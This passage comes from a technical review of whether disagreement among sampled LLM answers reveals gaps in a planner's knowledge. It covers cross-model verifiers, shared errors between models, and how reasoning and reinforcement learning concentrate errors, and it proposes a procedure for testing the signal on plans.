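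More samples from the same prompt will not expose a repeated error, so a user might ask the model to review its answer instead. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the model's estimate of whether its answer was true had an AUROC of only 0.66 on repeated errors.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, give another reason for caution. They asked ten models to write something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new question. The researchers tested 491 concepts this way and compared the results with how often each model made errors that physicians had confirmed in clinical cases. Models whose judgements matched their own writing more often also made more of these errors, even after controlling for benchmark scores.

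The correlation across ten models suggests that a model's approval of its own plan is weak evidence that the plan is safe. It does not show that consistency causes errors, and this kind of consistency is different from agreement between samples.

### Having another model read the answer

The remaining option is to consult something outside the model, such as a simulator, an expert or another model. Tan and colleagues use another model in their cross-model probe:

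1. Model $M$ answers the question.
2. A verifier, model $V$, reads the question and $M$'s answer. It does not write an answer of its own.
3. One small classifier looks at $M$'s internal activity and another at $V$'s. Each has learned from labelled answers to give wrong ones a higher score.
4. The software combines the two scores.

The combined score is

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

and the researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ that worked best on separate validation questions.

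Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the classifiers had trained on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they had trained on the other set. The method needs no extra samples because the verifier reads the answer only once.

The verifier's size seems to matter more than its family. Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions. For repeated errors on these questions, the classifier based on Qwen's own activity had an AUROC of 0.825.

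| Verifier | Combined AUROC | Weight on verifier, λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 | 0.85 |

Changing from a small verifier to a large one added about 0.03, compared with about 0.01 for changing the model family. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight for the smaller model's activity was zero. Much of the gain may therefore come from the larger verifier's greater knowledge, and someone who already uses the most capable model available has no larger one to use as a verifier.

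### Comparing the answers of several models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, have other models answer the question themselves. They measure how similar a model's samples are to each other, $S_{\text{own}}$, and how similar they are to the other models' samples, $S_{\text{cross}}$. From these they define

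$$AU = 1 - S_{\text{own}}, \qquad EU = S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{cross}}, \qquad TU = AU + EU = 1 - S_{\text{cross}}$$

$AU$ is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, $EU$ epistemic uncertainty and $TU$ the total. If a model gives the same answer every time and its average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, $AU$ is 0 but $EU$ and $TU$ are both 0.7. The model's agreement with itself cancels when $AU$ and $EU$ are added, so $TU$ depends only on how much its answers differ from the other models' answers.

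The tests covered five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten sets of tasks, including questions, translation and summaries. With ten samples per question for each measure, the AUROC over all tasks was 0.75 for the total and 0.71 for disagreement within one model. On short factual questions, using the total instead of disagreement within one model raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

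Comparison with other models' answers helped most in identifying errors when the first model's own samples agreed. Among the 5 percent of answers with the least internal disagreement, wrong answers differed clearly more from other models' answers than right answers did. Systems that query a second model only when the first model's samples disagree therefore miss errors that every sample repeats.

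The gains were small on questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of valid answers, but the gains would also be small if the models had learned the same falsehoods and so agreed on them. Comparison with weaker models can also lower AUROC. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five on mathematics word problems, and its AUROC there fell from 0.73 to 0.63. On trivia, however, the total did better than internal disagreement when the tested model was much larger than the others.

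Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, compare models at every token. As a small model without reasoning training writes a solution, they measure how unlikely a larger reasoning model finds its choices:

$$s_t = -\sum_y p_{\text{small}}(y)\,\log p_{\text{large}}(y)$$

Suppose the small model gives "microwave" a probability of 0.99 as the next word and the large model gives it 0.01. The small model's entropy is only 0.06 nats, but $s_t$ is 4.6, so $s_t$ can catch a confident mistake that entropy would miss.

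In practice, $s_t$ mostly flagged places where the small model was already uncertain. On two sets of mathematics problems, the 100 highest values of $s_t$ predicted wrong solutions with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.85, compared with 0.72 and 0.82 for the small model's own entropy. The largest differences came early, often at words that set out how to solve the problem. When the large model chose only the 8 percent of tokens with the most disagreement, the small model recovered most of the large model's performance. This is good evidence that a few early planning choices can decide whether a solution succeeds.

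### How often two models share an error

A second model is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistake. The evidence on how often models share mistakes seems to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6 percent of the errors that Qwen2.5 14B repeated. But in Ding's small check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option in 10 of the 14 cases where both were wrong, about twice as often as expected by chance.

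The two figures have different denominators. Tan and colleagues divide by all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions the other model gets right, while Ding divides only by the questions that both models get wrong. Suppose model A repeats an error on 100 questions, and model B gets 70 of them right. On 20 of the other 30, B's most common answer is the same wrong answer as A's, but all of B's samples agree on only 10 of those 20. Tan and colleagues' measure gives 10 out of 100, or 10 percent, and Ding's gives 20 out of 30, or 67 percent.

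We can put Ding's result on a more similar scale. GPT-4.1 got about 24 of the 46 questions wrong, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared roughly 42 percent of its errors. That is still far above 9.6 percent. Three other differences could account for the rest:

- GPQA has only four options, so two wrong models often match by chance, whereas a trivia question has countless possible wrong answers.
- Tan and colleagues require all of the second model's samples to repeat the error, while Ding requires only the most common answer to match.
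- GPQA questions are harder, and some of their keys may be wrong.

The 9.6 percent figure is too optimistic for someone who asks the second model only once, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples will usually confirm the error.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's unanimous answers are wrong, and a second model agrees with 85 percent of the right ones. If the second model also agrees with 10 percent of the wrong ones, about 3 percent of the answers both models accept are wrong. If it agrees with 42 percent of the wrong ones, about 11 percent are wrong. Requiring the models to agree lowers the error rate in both cases, but by less when they share more errors.

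None of these experiments tested shared errors in plans for physical tasks. Having a second model read the plan probably works better than having it write its own, because two good plans can differ in many ways. Reading would not help if the second model had also learned that metal is safe in a microwave. The user would then need a source that doesn't depend on either model, such as the microwave's manual.

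## Why some errors agree and others scatter

A gap in a model's expertise can show up as disagreement in two ways. Some of its sampled plans may be right and others wrong, or the wrong plans may differ from each other. If every plan is wrong, a user's chance of noticing the gap depends on how much the plans differ. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how reasoning affects this. One finds that a model's errors agree more when it reasons before answering, and the other finds that errors scatter more the longer a model reasons.

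### The same model with reasoning on and off

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, by Asaad Althoubi, uses Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with a prompt template setting that controls whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Because the model's parameters stay the same, the effect of reasoning can be separated from differences in size and training data, which is usually impossible when comparing different models.

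Althoubi tested Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off, along with two Olmo 3 models that reason and two Gemma 3 models that don't. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately makes eight models. Each answered 1,171 questions eight times at temperature 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples. The questions came from three sets of open-answer mathematics problems (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA (four options) and MMLU-Pro (up to ten).

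The study measures agreement among wrong answers only. If $n$ of a question's samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

$C$ is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose two of eight samples are right, and of the six wrong ones, four give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. Then $C$ is $(4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5)$, or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six gave 12, and 0 if all six differed.

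| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. The confidence interval excludes zero in only six of them, so the evidence for a general increase depends on all ten changes being in the same direction. If increases and decreases were equally likely and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise about once in a thousand tries, but these comparisons involve only two sets of parameters and aren't fully independent.

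Qwen3 got far fewer questions wrong with reasoning on, and the questions it still got wrong might be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which Qwen3 gave at least two wrong answers in each mode. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such questions, and the index rose in all nine, by a median of 0.124.

Wrong answer keys could explain some of the rise, as they could some of the repeated errors of larger models. They probably don't explain all of it, because the rise appears on five quite different benchmarks.

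Althoubi also reports that reasoning cut the number of distinct answers on the mathematics problems roughly in half. Unlike the collision index, this count can fall just because the model makes fewer mistakes, so it is weaker evidence. On MATH-500, the 8B model got about 620 of 4,000 samples wrong without reasoning and about 170 wrong with it.

The index still rose on the multiple-choice sets, where the options are the same in both modes. Althoubi argues that a preference for certain positions can't explain this, because the parameters and the prompt stay fixed. That doesn't seem to rule it out, since a model could favour a position more strongly in one mode than in the other. Only shuffling the options would show whether it does.

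### Fewer errors, but harder to notice

Reasoning also made the model right more often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions it answered correctly in fewer than half its samples fell from 0.369 to 0.136.

By these averages, the model would mostly get 369 of 1,000 questions wrong without reasoning and 136 with it. If its samples agreed on 30 percent of those wrong questions without reasoning and 60 percent with it, a check for disagreement would miss 111 errors without reasoning and 82 with it. Reasoning would then reduce the number of missed errors, even though each remaining error would be twice as likely to be missed.

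Voting shows a similar balance. On MATH-500, taking the most common of eight answers instead of a single one cut errors by about a quarter, both for models with reasoning and for those without it. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points for the models without reasoning and by 1.1 points for the reasoning models, which had less room to improve because they were already close to 100 percent.

Agreement remained a good way to rank answers in both modes, although it was slightly better without reasoning:

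| AUROC of agreement | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B, other four benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| 32B, other four benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

These scores can be high even though errors have become more alike, because right answers agree more than wrong ones do. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 question still differ about half the time. How much reasoning lowers the scores depends on the benchmark. On GPQA, the scores are almost identical with reasoning on or off, at 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning lowered the smaller model's score from 0.85 to 0.72 and the larger model's from 0.87 to 0.77.

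Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident, which might outvote a wrong answer that several samples share. Across all eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five reached the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

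Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5 percent of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56 percent of the time. If all eight samples give the answer 12, no set of weights can produce another winner. The tests did not include methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting, but these can't help either when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

The probability a model gives its answer's own tokens may even reverse its meaning when reasoning is turned on. When Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals, a high probability counted in favour of the 8B model's answer with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. The suggested explanation is that the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, so the probability mostly reflects how firmly the reasoning pointed to that answer, whether or not it was correct. This result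 is only a hint, because it comes from one fit per model without error margins, and the 32B model showed no such reversal.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error repeats from run to run. They use a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance measures how much individual runs differ from that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if every run makes the same mistake, and it approaches 1 as variance comes to account for all of the error.

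For software tasks, the target is to pass every test. If a model's programs pass a given test with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Dividing gives an incoherence of exactly $p$. Over many tests, if each counts equally, the formula becomes

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

Incoherence is the probability that a new run would pass a test that a randomly chosen failed run did not. A model that always passes eight of ten tests and always fails the other two has an incoherence of 0, because trying again never helps. A model that passes each test half the time has an incoherence of 0.5, because trying again fixes half the failures.

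Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern held on GPQA, on questions about AI safety, and on SWE-Bench, in which an agent has to fix reported bugs in real software. The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, with at least 30 samples per task.

Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so a second comparison split the runs on each task at their median length. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent on both GPQA and SWE-Bench, although the two halves had similar accuracy. Comparing runs within a task removes differences between tasks, but it doesn't show that length causes the scatter. A run may grow long because the model keeps switching between approaches, which would also make its result less predictable.

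Incoherence did not vary consistently with capability. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent in their errors on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose. The trend on the hardest questions is noisy, and the Llama 3 models did not follow it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. Since these networks ran at temperature 0, the variance was presumably between starting points, not between samples for one task.

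Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their bias term also covers consistent errors caused by missing knowledge. A planner that has never learned not to put metal in a microwave would repeat that mistake and show high bias without pursuing any unusual goal.

### Whether the two results conflict

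Part of the apparent conflict comes from the measures. The collision index ignores right answers, whereas incoherence also counts variation between right and wrong ones. With multiple-choice questions, the relation between the two can be worked out exactly for one version of incoherence, based on squared errors, which Hägele and colleagues report alongside their main version. If a share $p$ of the samples is right and two wrong samples match with probability $C$, then

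$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{1 + p - C(1-p)}{2}$$

Incoherence therefore falls as wrong answers become more alike, but rises as the model becomes more accurate. For a question with the 8B Qwen3 model's average values on GPQA, $p$ is 0.50 and $C$ is 0.65 without reasoning, which gives an incoherence of 0.59. With reasoning, $p$ rises to 0.63 and $C$ to 0.77, and incoherence rises to 0.67. So wrong answers can become more alike even as measured incoherence rises.

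This does not explain everything, because the longer runs within a task were about as accurate as the shorter ones. By the formula, the longer runs' higher incoherence on GPQA probably means that their wrong answers differed more from one another. The GPQA samples also came from ten prompts with different worked examples, so the prompts may have caused some of the variation.

More importantly, the studies make different comparisons. Althoubi switches reasoning on or off, whereas the finding about length comes from comparing runs in which models happened to reason for more or less time. Hägele and colleagues also deliberately raised the reasoning limit in the models' settings, which made errors slightly more coherent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Errors therefore mostly become more alike when researchers allow a model more reasoning, but scatter when it reasons unusually long without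 being told to.

More reasoning also seems to stop helping beyond some point. Althoubi cites an experiment in which Ghosal and others forced models to keep reasoning past the point where they would normally have stopped. The models' answers became more varied and less accurate. The two studies are therefore compatible, though nobody has yet measured the collision index for short and long runs of the same model, which would be the most direct test.

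### What this suggests for long plans

Neither study compared long plans step by step, so what follows is an inference. Althoubi's result suggests that a model that reasons first will more often choose the same wrong overall approach in every sample. Hägele and colleagues' result suggests that the steps carrying out that approach will then differ more between samples as the number of actions grows.

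If an agent makes a random slip in 2 percent of its steps, only 36 percent of its 50-step runs will contain no slip, and the slips will fall in different places. If it has also learned that metal is safe in a microwave, every run that reaches the microwave will have the same fault. A user who compares whole action sequences will see plenty of disagreement, nearly all of it from the slips. To find the shared fault, the user has to check the approach itself.

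An experiment with short programs supports the idea that success depends heavily on the approach. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 programming problems that it solved sometimes but not always, then 25 programs from each sketch. When programs shared a sketch, their success rates moved towards 0 or 100 percent. Programs based on a bad sketch thus tended to fail together, while programs based on a different sketch for the same problem could succeed.

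For long plans, sampling many approaches and comparing them may therefore be more useful than running one approach many times. The comparison would still miss a wrong approach that appears in every sample.

### Post-training that narrows the choices

The same 2024 paper gave an early sign that post-training reduces variety. A version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite trained to follow instructions solved more problems than the original model on the first attempt, but the original solved more when both had many attempts. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in many models, though not all, and attributed it to a loss of diversity. Extra attempts help little if they produce nearly the same wrong program.

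In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this training narrows only the wording of solutions or also the choice between different approaches. The study compares versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B that had learned from worked solutions with the same models after reinforcement learning.

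Each model generated 128 sampled continuations for each of 200 partial solutions to competition mathematics problems. Another language model grouped the continuations by meaning. The table shows the average change after reinforcement learning.

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations in the largest group | +0.033 | +0.070 |
| Entropy over the groups | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Number of groups | −2.25 | −7.97 |

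In a separate test, the researchers showed four models fixed pairs of continuations and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between them. Reinforcement learning made the split less even when the continuations took different approaches, and in three of the four models this effect was larger than when they were different wordings of one approach. The lost variety therefore includes differences in approach, which comparing plans is meant to detect.

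A smaller spread can also be a sign of learning, which Saha and colleagues checked using mazes. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B solved 13.0 percent of mazes, up from 7.6 percent, visited fewer different places, and was less likely to walk into walls. But when software blocked all illegal moves, the model solved 62.6 percent without reinforcement learning and only 39.2 percent with it. So the training taught the model more about walls but also made it try fewer of the legal routes.

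The average probability that Qwen3-8B would backtrack at a dead end also rose, from 0.007 to 0.154. A model can therefore get better at recovering from mistakes even as its plans become less varied.

These results cover only mazes and competition mathematics, and the partial solutions came from attempts that had reached the right answer. They show that a model produces fewer distinct continuations from a sound partial solution, but not that its final wrong answers become more alike. Althoubi measured wrong answers directly, but varied whether reasoning was switched on, not how the model was trained. Reinforcement learning plausibly leads to repeated errors, but neither study tests the full link from training to wrong answers.

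### Training a model to vary its answers

If training can make samples too similar, further training might restore some variety. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) tried this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had found that all ten samples were identical in about 12 percent of the cases where Llama 3 8B gave a wrong answer to a question about a short text.

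One method trains the model on several wordings of each correct answer. Another uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Here the preferred output lists the correct answer in varied wordings, and the rejected one repeats it in nearly the same words. Neither method rewards the model for giving different facts. The hope is that the model will vary only the wording when it knows the answer, and give different answers when it doesn't.

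The table averages the AUROC of semantic entropy over the three models and three sets of questions, calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| One wording per answer | 0.74 |
| Several wordings per answer | 0.75 |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.75 |
| Several wordings, then preference for varied lists | 0.76 |

Ordinary training with one wording per answer produces about half of the largest gain, so varied wording accounts for only part of the improvement. The clearest benefit is that fewer errors are missed. With the threshold set so that 80 percent of right answers passed, the share of wrong answers that passed fell from 33.7 to 19.0 percent on one set of questions and from 30.3 to 22.4 percent on another.

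On trivia questions, training with several wordings lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 69 to 61 percent and Qwen2.5's from 59 to 52 percent. This drop makes the AUROC scores harder to interpret. A model that starts to give scattered wrong answers to easy questions gains errors that are easy to detect, so its score can rise even if its old repeated errors remain. Li, Dai and Li report that the entropy of a trained model's answers also predicts the original model's errors, which suggests that new mistakes alone don't explain the gain.

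Simpler ways of adding variety, such as a higher temperature, did worse than the training in their tests. They acknowledge that their method works less well when a question has several right answers, which would also be a problem for plans. The experiments covered only short answers. A planner trained this way that had never learned of an alternative might describe the soup in the metal pot in ten different ways and still microwave the pot each time.

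## How to test the signal before relying on it

Published AUROCs for disagreement between samples range from below 0.5 to above 0.95, depending on the model, the tasks and the comparison rule, so anyone relying on the signal for a particular planner has to measure it on that planner's own tasks first. The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have run parts of it, mostly on question answering, but apparently nobody has run all of it on plans.

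1. **Choose task families.** Divide the planner's work into kinds of task narrow enough that one piece of missing knowledge would affect most tasks of a kind. "Heating food in a microwave" is better than "cooking". Include families on which the planner will probably fail, and word the requests clearly, because ambiguity also causes disagreement.
2. **Establish the gaps.** For each task, draw one plan the way the deployed system will, and grade it with a simulator, a validator or an expert who hasn't seen the other samples. Decide in advance what failure rate within a family counts as a gap.
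3. **Draw the plans.** Sample at least ten more plans per task in separate conversations, with the same model version, temperature and tools. Repeat this with a reworded prompt and shuffled lists.
4. **Compare outcomes.** Fix the comparison rule before looking at the grades. Choose the threshold for flagging a task on half of the families and test it on the other half.
5. **Report both kinds of error.** Give the share of gap tasks that the signal missed and the share of other tasks that it flagged.

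Grading plans by executing them needs some care, because a plan can run to the end and still fail. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested plans from six language models in a simulated kitchen with human-written rules. Up to 56 percent of a model's plans contained a latent failure, which doesn't stop the plan but keeps it from reaching its goal. Most of these failures had irreversible consequences. A tester who counted every completed plan as a success would mistake many gaps in the models' knowledge for expertise.

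### A thousand tasks

Suppose a tester writes 50 families of 20 tasks each, and the planner has an expertise gap in ten of the families, so 200 tasks have a gap and 800 don't. The signal flags 15 percent of the tasks without a gap. The table shows the results if it flags 70 percent of the tasks with a gap, and if repeated errors cut that to 35 percent.

| | 70% of gaps flagged | 35% of gaps flagged |
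|---|---|---|
| Detected gaps | 140 | 70 |
| False alarms | 120 | 120 |
| Flags that are right | 54% | 37% |
| Tasks without a flag | 740 | 810 |
| Missed gaps | 60 | 130 |
| Unflagged tasks that hide a gap | 8% | 16% |

In the second case, agreement provides almost no reassurance. A task picked at random has a 20 percent chance of a gap, and the chance is still 16 percent when the samples agree. Accuracy alone would hide this problem, because the weaker signal's 75 percent sounds respectable even though never flagging a task would be correct 80 percent of the time.

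The number of families matters more than the number of tasks. If the 200 gap tasks were independent, a measured detection rate of 70 percent would have a 95 percent interval of about 64 to 76 percent. But tasks in one family share a gap. If all the tasks in a family gave the same result, the tester would have only ten independent results, seven of them detections, and the interval would run from 35 to 93 percent.

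### Supplying the missing knowledge

The test so far can show that disagreement and missing knowledge occur together, but hard tasks could produce both. A tester can check whether missing knowledge causes the disagreement by giving the model that knowledge and sampling plans again. If it does, disagreement should fall and success should rise.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) defines the uncertainty that added context can remove as the entropy without the context minus the average entropy with it, which is also how mutual information is calculated.

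Nan, He and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing experiment in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*. They had a model answer hard physics and chemistry questions ten times each and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. A second model read the ten answers and named the fact or concept that seemed to be missing. A web search then found a short passage about it, and the first model answered ten more times with the passage in its prompt.

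| Model | Physics: entropy | Physics: right answers | Chemistry: entropy | Chemistry: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 → 1.59 | 28% → 35% | 1.90 → 1.64 | 31% → 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.81 → 1.65 | 39% → 43% | 1.88 → 1.63 | 42% → 50% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 0.94 | 30% → 72% | 1.77 → 0.71 | 37% → 74% |
| o1-mini | 1.39 → 1.05 | 50% → 71% | 1.58 → 1.33 | 52% → 57% |

Entropy fell and accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, as the explanation predicts, but the smaller changes are hard to interpret. Nan and colleagues chose questions whose first ten answers happened to vary a lot, so a second set of ten would probably vary less even without a passage. They compared the new answers only with the original ones, so some of the measured drop in entropy may come from this selection. In another experiment, just clarifying the question cut Llama's entropy by 24 percent on questions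 they had attributed to missing knowledge. Supplying the knowledge in physics cut entropy by 13 percent, although the questions were different.

GPT-4o's gains are too large to dismiss this way. But a web search about a published question may return the answer itself, and a model that copies it hasn't filled a gap in its expertise.

Giving a model facts also doesn't teach it skills. Nan and colleagues inspected 40 of the questions by hand and found that the model still got 23 wrong with the passage, usually because of slips in logic or in long calculations. A lack of expertise can be a lack of skill, so a planner that doesn't improve when given the facts may still lack expertise.

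### Removing knowledge on purpose

A tester can also start with a planner that has the knowledge and take it away. van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, did this with 400 questions about short texts. GPT-4o-mini answered each question ten times with the full text, with shortened versions, and with no text. If $H_0$ is the entropy without the text and $H(C)$ the entropy with context $C$, the resolution ratio is

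$$\rho_R = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H(C))}{H_0}$$

and van Buuren sets it to 0 when $H_0$ is 0. The full text removed about 80 percent of the entropy, which is good evidence that missing information can cause disagreement.

A model that lacks knowledge doesn't always give varied answers. On 175 questions, the model was always right when given the text and gave varied answers without it. On another 41, it was always right with the text but repeated one wrong answer without it. Checking for disagreement would therefore miss 41 of these 216 questions, or 19 percent. However, some of the 41 may not reflect a lack of knowledge. When asked without the text what "AFC" stands for, the model answered "Asian Football Confederation", a real organisation but not the American football conference in the text.

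The resolution ratio is 0 for a repeated error, just as it is for an answer the model already knew. A test of missing knowledge therefore has to include tasks on which the samples agree, and to track success as well as entropy. Suppose a planner's sampled plans all microwave soup in a metal pot. Given the information that metal can spark, the planner uses a ceramic bowl in half of its plans. Success rises from 0 to 50 percent, but entropy also rises, from 0 to 0.69 nats. A tester who expected disagreement to fall would wrongly conclude that the planner hadn't lacked any knowledge.

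### Controls for a test on plans

Text in a prompt can change a model's answers without filling a gap in its knowledge. *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that a search had returned, and most methods became clearly less accurate and less certain on two of three sets of tasks. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a model judged answers with and without retrieved text, and the text raised its uncertainty on 14 to 29 percent of items, depending on the question set. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading context can make models give wrong answers with high certainty, so disagreement can also fall because the text was persuasive and false.

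A test on plans should therefore sample from four versions of each prompt:

- the original prompt, to measure how much disagreement changes by chance;
- the prompt with irrelevant text of the same length;
- the prompt with the missing knowledge;
- the prompt with a false rule, to see whether the planner adopts whatever it reads.

The knowledge should be a general rule, such as "metal can spark in a microwave", not a plan to copy. If the gap is real, the rule should raise success across the whole family by more than the irrelevant text does. Where the planner's samples disagreed at first, the rule should also reduce their disagreement by more than the irrelevant text does.

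In the cleanest test, a tester could invent a kitchen appliance, write a manual for it, and delete one rule. The planner can't have learned that rule in training, so the tester knows exactly what is missing. But this test would probably make the signal look better than it is, because a deleted rule only leaves the planner uninformed, while a false belief from training may produce the same wrong plan every time.

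### Lucky guesses

Published scores for multiple-choice questions have an upper limit that has nothing to do with the signal's quality. Althoubi derives this "guessing ceiling" by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. If $a$ is the model's accuracy and $c$ the chance of guessing right, the share of questions it knows is

$$K = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

No signal computed from the model's output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so a lucky guess outranks a random error only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is then

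$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on the four-option GPQA questions, which gives a $K$ of 0.181. On this account, 53 percent of its right answers were lucky guesses, so the highest AUROC that agreement could reach is 0.735. Its actual AUROC was 0.605, which is a much better result relative to a maximum of 0.735 than to a maximum of 1.

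But the ceiling depends on the assumption about guessing. If a model gets some questions wrong because it has learned something false, it guesses less often than the formula assumes, so fewer of its right answers are lucky and the true ceiling is higher. If it never guesses, the ceiling is 1. Blind guessing rarely produces a successful plan, so $c$ is close to 0 and the ceiling is close to 1. Even leaving aside that plans are harder to compare, a signal can therefore look worse on multiple-choice questions than it would on plans.

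### Length as a rival signal

Models tend to write more on problems they get wrong, so answer length can predict failure without repeated sampling. In Althoubi's study, length alone predicted failure on MATH-500 with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.87 across the four Qwen3 configurations. Agreement between eight samples beat length by only 0.05 to 0.11, far less than it beat chance.

Other signals can also mainly reflect length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the answers of Qwen3 8B gave an AUROC of 0.81, which fell to 0.47 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found that most of the uncertainty scores it examined for translations by Llama 3.1 8B also rose or fell with the length of the output.

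The grader can make this worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that some automatic graders also favour certain lengths. If a grader wrongly rejects long answers and a signal gives them high uncertainty, the signal scores higher for predicting the grader's mistakes.

For plans, the equivalent baseline is the number of steps, since a longer plan has more places to vary and to fail. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar baseline in tests of four models as agents, over runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Disagreement between plans should predict failure better than the number of steps does before anyone spends money on ten samples.

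### Thresholds on a new model

A signal can still rank answers well on a new model but need a new threshold. Althoubi used answers from Gemma 3 models to fit a formula that turns six signals into a confidence score, then applied it to Olmo 3 models. The AUROC was 0.84, nearly as good as the 0.87 of a formula fitted on Olmo 3. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for the Olmo 3 formula. A user who accepted every answer above 90 percent confidence could accept far more errors than intended. Conformal thresholds set on one model can also be wrong for another.

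Even one model may need several thresholds. Lin and colleagues found that averaging over whole runs can hide overconfidence that appears only at late steps. They also showed that accurate confidence in each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole run. For example, if each of ten steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the plan succeeds about 35 percent of the time when failures are independent, but 90 percent when they always occur together.

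### Majority voting on hard questions

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee better decisions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a majority vote over 64, using two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama.

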